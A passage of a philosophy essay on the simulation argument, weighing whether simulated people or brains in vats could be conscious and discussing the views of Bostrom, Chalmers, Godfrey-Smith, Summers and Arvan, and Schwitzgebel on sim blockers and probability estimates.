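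If pN is large, the possibility that only simulated people are conscious doesn't cancel out the possibility that only unsimulated people are. Suppose you start with a 0.999 probability of being simulated, then become convinced that one of these possibilities is true, with an even chance of each. By the averaging rule, your probability of being simulated falls to 0.50. The first possibility can raise it only from 0.999 to 1, while the second can lower it to 0. The two would balance only if you had started at 0.50.

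### Brains that somebody has to feed

If simulated people can't be conscious, we could still be biosims, whose biological brains are connected to a simulation. The same formula applies to biosims if N is the number of histories' worth of brains that each advanced civilization connects to simulations, which is probably much smaller than the N for simulated people.

One reason is speed. A biological brain takes fifty years to live through fifty years, and in that time Bostrom's planet-sized computer could run more than 10¹⁵ complete histories. Another is upkeep. Godfrey-Smith says simulated minds take few resources to maintain only if they are conscious software, perhaps on solar-powered computers, because anything biological needs food. He complains that *The Matrix* gets this backwards, because its machines use people as a source of electricity when feeding them would take energy. Chalmers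 agrees that pure sims are probably easier to make in large numbers, and says statistical arguments like Bostrom's therefore tend to support pure simulation.

Energy alone wouldn't stop a very advanced civilization from running biosims. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a hundred billion brains, roughly the number of people who have ever lived, would use about 3 × 10²¹ joules if each lasted fifty years. That is around five years of humanity's present energy use, a small amount for a civilization that turns planets into computers. Biosims would be rare because somebody would have to want each history enough to grow all those brains and wait for decades, whereas pure simulations could be run by the million as a side project.

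If pN for biosims is 0.001, f is also 0.001. Bostrom makes the general point that we can't be absolutely certain we aren't brains in vats, but we have no ground for serious doubt if they make up a small enough proportion of all brains.

### Summers and Arvan on brains in vats

Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that we might have to be brains in vats to live in a simulation. They rely on two views about consciousness. According to *panpsychism*, properties of consciousness, or simpler properties that make it up, are fundamental features of matter, like mass and charge. According to *panqualityism*, physical things have qualities such as redness and greenness whether or not anyone experiences them, and conscious beings can become aware of these qualities.

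Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Brains seem to work at least partly as analogue devices. The size of a neuron's electrical pulse can matter, and neurons influence one another through electric fields that vary continuously.
2. Experienced qualities seem to be analogue too, since an orange colour can vary continuously in hue and brightness.
3. If panpsychism or panqualityism is true, having experiences like ours may require a system that physically handles these quantities in the right way.
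4. A digital computer handles only numbers that stand for them.
5. So digitally simulated people may have no experiences, or only incoherent ones.

They don't claim that either view is true, only that both are serious enough that Bostrom needs to argue for substrate independence instead of assuming it.

"Real Heat and Real Minds in a Simulated World" illustrates step 4 with a mercury thermometer. A program can assign numbers to the mercury's expansion, but no mercury expands in the computer. That is true, but a digital thermometer contains no mercury either, and it still measures temperature. Whether the missing expansion matters depends on whether consciousness is more like the mercury or more like the measurement, and functionalists and their critics disagree about this.

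Panpsychism also seems an odd reason to rule out conscious computers, because chips are made of matter. If electrons have some trace of experience in a brain, they have it in a processor too. A panpsychist who rules out conscious computers has to say that these traces combine into a mind in a brain but not in a chip. Panpsychists call the question of how the traces combine the *combination problem*, and until somebody solves it, it is hard to say which systems have minds.

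Summers and Arvan consider whether advanced civilizations could run analogue ancestor simulations instead of digital ones. They doubt it, because analogue computers have fallen behind digital ones in size, cost and precision, and existing ones use only a few quantities, such as voltage and frequency. A machine that reproduced every physical property that might matter to experience could just be another brain.

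That leaves brains in vats, and Summers and Arvan think few civilizations would connect large numbers of them to lives like ours. They argue that people who use virtual worlds mostly want to be wizards or action heroes, not to spend decades with boredom, disease and no easy way to quit. They also think a civilization that had survived so long would probably be too decent to imprison people in such a world. These points are sensible, but present-day players also spend many hours driving simulated lorries and running simulated farms. Predicting what anyone will want after another thousand years of technology is mostly guesswork, as Summers and Arvan partly concede.

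### Whether anyone else is there

They also argue that this kind of simulation would undermine more of our knowledge than Chalmers allows. If you are a biosim and digital people feel nothing, then for all you know you are the only conscious being in your world. Your friends' pains would be unreal, and most of your beliefs about what you owe other people would be false. If panqualityism is true, you would also be wrong about the grass, because simulated grass would lack the greenness of real grass.

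How lonely a biosim should feel depends on how many brains share its simulation. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, imagines simulators who make a million simulations of one person each and a single simulation of a billion people. A randomly chosen inhabitant is then a thousand times as likely to be in the big simulation as in a small one. The same calculation applies to brains in vats. Sharing might also save money, since one simulated world can serve many brains. But Schwitzgebel warns that small simulations may be so much cheaper that we can't be confident of living in a large one.

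Summers and Arvan expect Chalmers to reply that a biosim's words refer to things in the simulation. "Green" would then mean a digital property that the simulated grass has, so "grass is green" would be true. The same reply could treat "pain" as a word for the digital states of the people around the biosim. Summers and Arvan answer that such words have two readings. Chalmers is right if "green" refers to whatever structure the grass has, but if it refers to the quality itself, the biosim is badly mistaken.

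The reply works much better for grass than for people. A biosim who learns that nobody else feels anything won't be comforted to hear that others are "in pain" in a sense that involves no feeling. Chalmers denies that pain is just whatever plays the pain role, so he probably wouldn't defend other minds this way. He seems more likely to reject step 5, since he thinks the right organization brings experience with it. If he is right, the simulated neighbours do have feelings.

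Panqualityism would cause him a different problem. His defence of simulation realism includes the point that apples lack the simple, primitive redness they seem to have, whether or not we are in a simulation. If unsimulated apples have a quality like that and simulated ones don't, the simulated world is further from how things look than the unsimulated one. The same might be true of heat. If a quality of hotness pervades real fires, a simulated fire could melt and boil everything in its own world that a real fire would, and still lack that quality.

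### Sim blockers and what people believe

Chalmers uses the term *sim blocker* for anything that would stop most humanlike beings from being sims. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+* he lists six main ones:

- Unsimulated beings die out before they create sims.
- They choose not to create sims.
- Intelligent sims are impossible.
- Conscious sims are impossible.
- Sims take too much computing power.
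- Simulators avoid creating sims that are conscious.

Chalmers adds that unsimulated beings might create more humanlike beings outside simulations than inside them, or that we might be alone in the galaxy and never create any sims. His list includes Bostrom's first two alternatives, but Bostrom treats consciousness and computing power as background assumptions. Chalmers thinks this division is fairly arbitrary. In his own version, we should be highly confident that either we are sims, or humanlike sims are impossible, or they are possible but few unsimulated humanlike beings will create them.

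If simulated people can't be conscious, the simulation hypothesis loses nearly all the support that the simulation argument gave it. The argument in this form is unaffected, because its conclusion already allows for that possibility.

Godfrey-Smith doubts both that simulated brains could have experiences and that anyone would bother to make them in large numbers. Chalmers replies that even a sceptic should give at least a 10 percent chance to conscious humanlike sims being possible, and another 10 percent to somebody creating many of them. If the two are independent,

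0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

so there is a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are sims. Chalmers thinks that is high enough to take the hypothesis seriously. Godfrey-Smith later gave the same 10 percent figure for roughly humanlike experience in a simulation, so he can't easily object to the first number.

It is more doubtful that the two numbers are independent. The second should be the chance that people would create many conscious sims *if they could*. Learning that sims would be conscious, and could really suffer, might deter decent simulators and lower that chance. It might also raise it by attracting people who want simulated descendants or hope to live in a simulation themselves. The result also depends on how the averaging is done. With pN at 1,000, the observer-favouring rule raises the same 1 percent to 91 percent, and Godfrey-Smith's doubts would then have very little effect.

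Schwitzgebel quotes Chalmers's estimate in *Reality+* that the chance we live in a simulation is "at least 25 percent or so". The same multiplication would give that figure if both factors were 50 percent. Schwitzgebel puts the chance at 0.1 to 1 percent, which he considers small but high enough to worry about. Bostrom speaks of a "substantial probability" and generally avoids giving a number, partly because a number might suggest more precision than anyone has.
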